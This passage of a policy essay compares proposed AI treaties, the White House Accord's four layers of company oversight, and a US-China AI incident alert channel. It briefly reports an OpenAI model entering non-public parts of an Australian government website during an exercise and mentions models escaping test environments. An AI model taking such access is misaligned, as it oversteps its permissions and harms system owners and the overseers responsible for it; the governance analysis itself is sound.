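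The conditional treaty would let development continue unless auditors found the risk unacceptable. It could build on institutes that several governments already have, so no state would have to hand its companies over to a new world agency. The main difficulty is deciding who can order a pause. If every institute had to agree, a government could veto a pause to protect its own company. If a majority were enough, the United States or China might be outvoted and ignore the decision. Baruch and Gromyko argued about a similar problem in 1946.

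Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by setting a limit so low that nobody has to judge whether a particular model is dangerous. Their limit of 10²⁴ operations is a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. It would leave existing AI services running but stop developers from training anything like today's leading models. People who think superintelligence would probably be fatal may accept that restriction, but most AI companies and governments do not.

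A low limit is also hard to check. About 320 of the chips assumed in earlier examples could do 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, so inspectors would have to look beyond huge data centres. The draft would require any group of more than about 16 top AI chips to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but if training became six times as efficient, they could produce an equally capable model in ten months.

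For this reason, the agreement would also ban research that made training more efficient. The ban would address Larsen and colleagues' concern that developers would store up better methods during a slowdown and use them afterwards. But governments would have to police ideas and experiments as well as hardware, which would be much more intrusive and might restrict a lot of harmless computer science. Scher and colleagues accepted that the political will for their agreement did not exist. They thought it would work technically if states adopted it in 2025, but warned that progress in AI could make it less effective.

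The stricter treaty is not clearly the more centralized one, since how much a treaty forbids is separate from how much power its central body has. Scher and colleagues' treaty would set a much lower limit but leave states to punish violations, whereas the conditional treaty would permit larger models but let a network of institutes order a pause.

OpenAI's leaders were once closer to supporting a central authority. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, suggested that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need something like the IAEA. They also wanted people around the world to decide democratically on AI's limits, but admitted that they did not know how to design a process for this. Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, but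 the November proposal does not name a body to check them.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the other three.

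The four layers resemble ordinary corporate auditing much more than arms control. The auditors report to the company's own board, and no shared threshold obliges a company to inform its rivals or stop training. But the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, and they could use those meetings to negotiate such thresholds.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it "a start" and that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter professional standards, but her question is still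 a good one when a company can choose its own evaluator.

### The US-China incident channel

A few days before the accord, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Their summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). In the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House refers to "super intelligence" and promises the next exchange "by November 2026", while Beijing refers to AI and promises it "in November 2026".

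Neither the US nor China has publicly defined a reportable AI incident. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments' alert channel should allow swift warnings of serious incidents involving either country's models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public account of what qualifies as serious, who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for their dialogue. Bessent expected it to cover checks on advanced models before release and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary mentioned neither. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the two governments also plan to exchange good practices for testing models.

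By comparison, the 1988 agreement on missile launches specifies which events require notice, when the notice is due and what it must contain. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without similar criteria for AI, one side might mistake a technical accident for an attack. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics during an internal exercise. If a model had entered a Chinese hospital's computers instead, officials in Beijing might have blamed American spies.

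A modest first definition of a reportable incident could cover any case in which one country's AI model enters computers in the other country without permission. Both governments would gain from clearing up such cases quickly, and neither would have to limit its AI development. But they might hesitate to send a warning, because it would reveal what their models can break into. A wider definition that included escapes from test environments at home would give earlier warning but also reveal more.

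### International bodies and American opposition

Britain has proposed a compact on AI for the G20, whose leaders are due to meet in Florida. The G20 includes the United States and China, so a compact there would reach the governments that matter most. But because the G20 decides by consensus, the United States could block any strong wording or accept a text that commits it to very little.

Trump has rejected international controls on AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". China has been friendlier to international institutions. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization as a way to coordinate policy and share AI's benefits, but such a body would not need the power to inspect Chinese laboratories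 or stop their work.

An authority with power over American companies therefore has almost no chance while Trump is president. Reciprocal reporting has a better chance, because he has already accepted it in principle for AI incidents and it leaves each government in charge of its own companies.
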